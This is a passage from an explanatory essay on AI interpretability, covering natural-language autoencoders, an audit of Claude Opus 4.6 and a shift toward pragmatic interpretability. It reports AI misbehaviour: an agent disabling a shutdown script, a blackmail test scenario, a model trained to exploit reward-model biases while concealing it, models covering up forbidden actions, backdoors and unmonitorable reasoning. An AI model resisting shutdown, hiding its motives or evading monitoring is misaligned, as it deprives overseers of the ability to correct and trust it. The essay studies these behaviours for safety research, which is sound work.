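Many practical questions concern a known range of inputs, and a behavioural explanation may be enough to answer them. A company whose coding agent disables a shutdown script can rewrite the instructions and test them on the tasks the agent does. Explanations based on internal parts can also fail on new inputs. Wang and colleagues' circuit was found using sentences built from 15 templates, and some of its attention heads behaved unexpectedly when the sentences changed.

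The strength of this reply depends on how often the model will run and how bad a failure would be. A thousand runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). A rate that high would produce about 3,000 failures in a million similar runs. The thousand successes set no such limit for runs that differ from the test in a way that affects the model's behaviour.

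### Translating an activation into words

Changing prompts works best when researchers already have a hypothesis to test. For cases where they don't, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to read an activation as text. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

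1. The verbalizer receives a prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The researchers insert an activation from the residual stream where one of the prompt's tokens would normally go, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads those passages and outputs a vector.

Training tries to make the second vector match the original activation. If h is the activation, z the text and R(z) the reconstruction, the error is the average of

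‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus this error divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. If that average is 0.5 and the error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. A reconstructor that always output the mean, whatever the text, would score 0.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the activation from the text. The verbalizer outputs words, which can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, so it learns by reinforcement learning. This training makes it more likely to write descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions.

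The error measure doesn't reward readable text. In some early runs, the verbalizer's writing degenerated into garbage while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of ordinary texts. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty to limit how far the writing drifted. They also checked whether the text carried information in a hidden code, such as the order of its passages, in which case shuffling them should ruin the reconstruction. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each lowered the score only slightly.

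### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the responses.

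The audit also looked for evaluation awareness that the model didn't put into words. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the verbalizer's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

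Nobody can check such a description directly against what the model represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made evaluation awareness more or less likely and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated a description of the activation at each, and flagged the transcript if a grading model labelled any of the descriptions as showing awareness. On 186 descriptions that two of the researchers also graded, the grading model's labels matched theirs 97 percent of the time.

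The first comparison was between tests and real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model had never mentioned a test. The ordinary transcripts are an important control because the method flags a transcript if the grader flags any one of 50 descriptions. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 percent of descriptions, independently, the method would wrongly flag about 39 percent of transcripts.

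In the second check, the researchers added or subtracted a direction for "this is a test" while the model ran. Awareness in the descriptions rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers changed every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads. The result might only show that the verbalizer can report what they had put there.

For the third check, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

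Together these checks make it likely that the descriptions track something real about evaluation awareness, but they don't show how much of it there is. On the blackmail test, the descriptions revealed less awareness than the model's own written reasoning did, partly because they covered only 50 tokens of a response thousands of tokens long. The descriptions didn't mention being tested even at tokens right beside the words in which the model said it was.

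### A model with a planted motive

Nobody knows in advance what an audit of a normal model should find, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately given a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour.

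Agents that could use the verbalizer found the cause even without access to the training data. Typically an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, verbalized the model's activations, and read that adding chocolate was a known bias of reward models. The verbalizer also helped agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in either condition. They had features for individual biases but none for the idea that connected them.

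The advantage disappeared when agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study. They found the study almost immediately by searching for "reward model". The verbalizer did not help agents find significantly more of the individual biases either. The researchers had also revised the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, after deciding that the earlier rules undervalued it.

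The success is weaker evidence about the activations than it seems, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the model it was describing and so had itself learned about the Oxford study. An activation might have carried only "chocolate, added for approval", and the verbalizer could have added the rest from what it learned in training. This matters to anyone who wants to know what the activation contained, but hardly to an auditor, since the clue was correct either way.

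### Labels for a whole state

Anthropic presents the method as one that "does speak for itself", whereas trained researchers have to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders. The text is still a label, but for a different kind of thing. "Adds John" describes a neuron and should hold whenever the neuron fires strongly. A verbalizer's description applies to one activation, at one token of one text. It also describes the entire vector, so we can't tell which part of the activation led to which sentence. (The J-lens translates activations into words too, but only as scores for single tokens.)

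We can test part of such a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt revealing that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. The model usually answered with an even one. They changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the verbalizer's text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a direction. Adding this direction at a single token made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than adding a random direction. The edited text didn't include a particular answer, so this is reasonable evidence that the original phrase described something the model used. But the model's behaviour in this setting changed with small details of the prompt.

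Most sentences in a description get no such test, and many are false. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were right more often when they were about the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several tokens. Removing a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but not reliably enough to show whether a particular claim was true. All these checks concern claims about the text, and there is no comparable record for checking claims about what the model is planning or suspects.

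A description can also be wrong because it leaves something out. At a score of 0.7, the reconstruction misses 30 percent of the variance, and the score doesn't show whether the missing part affects the model's behaviour. The researchers also rescale every activation to the same length before describing it, so the verbalizer can't report anything the model encodes in a vector's length. And a model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger for some behaviour, which other methods can detect but the model may be unable to name.

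### Two teams change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had aimed to reverse engineer networks almost completely, explaining how a network computes everything it does. In December 2025 it announced a shift to what it called pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The shutdown study was one of the team's examples. The researchers stopped after reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt, because those methods had answered the question.

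Google DeepMind gave several reasons for the change. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, which showed no sign of going away. Backup components, like the spare name movers in GPT-2, made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models had also begun to do long tasks with many steps and tools, and existing methods worked poorly on these. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and error, but could not tell how useful a given improvement was. It learned more from practical tests, such as one showing that it was mostly wrong to predict that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would do better on unfamiliar data. Nanda (2025) made the same point in a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, using the Sonnet 4.5 audit, where a simple direction had worked better than more complex methods.

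The team pictures a network as having some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team is willing to ignore the tail, or to put limits on its influence, and accept an incomplete explanation.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the team's old aim as fully understanding a network by decomposing it into interpretable parts. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying models at several levels of abstraction. One reason is the need to explain why Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing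 it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The second reason also limits the approach that worked on Gemini. Rajamanoharan and Nanda got their hypothesis from the model's written reasoning. If the conflict between two instructions doesn't appear in that reasoning, researchers can still change the prompt, but they have to guess what to change.

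### The case for taking the whole network apart

Neither team claims that complete reverse engineering is impossible. Google DeepMind calls it one bet among several and says its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. A commenter on its announcement argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be used, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by the useful results it was likely to produce within ten years. This is a fair argument for funding some basic research, but it applies equally to research that never produces anything useful.

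A stronger argument for working out what a network's parts mean is that it might reveal behaviour nobody has seen yet. As testingthewaters points out, a founding paper of the field in 2021 compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and expressed the hope that this might reveal safety problems in models not yet built. A prompt experiment explains behaviour that someone has already elicited, and a verbalizer describes a state the model has already been in. Harmful behaviour could also come from the messy tail that the pragmatic approach sets aside. To rule that out, researchers would need the kind of bounds they have so far proved only for very small networks.

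If Cammarata is right about how readable most neurons are, the disappointing results that Google DeepMind lists for sparse autoencoders are less discouraging, because AI agents could experiment directly on a network's neurons and circuits at a scale that people can't. But backup components and long, many-step tasks would still complicate an explanation built from neurons, too.

Google DeepMind's team wants ambitious reverse engineering to be judged, like other methods, by whether it helps with real tasks. That standard seems right for claims about present usefulness. It is harder to apply to the hope that reverse engineering will predict new behaviour, since a task with known inputs can't measure that. Researchers could test part of this hope by planting rare triggers in models and asking other teams to find them without seeing them set off. A backdoor that a model can't describe in words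 would be a good place to start, because ordinary prompts and a verbalizer may not be enough to find it.
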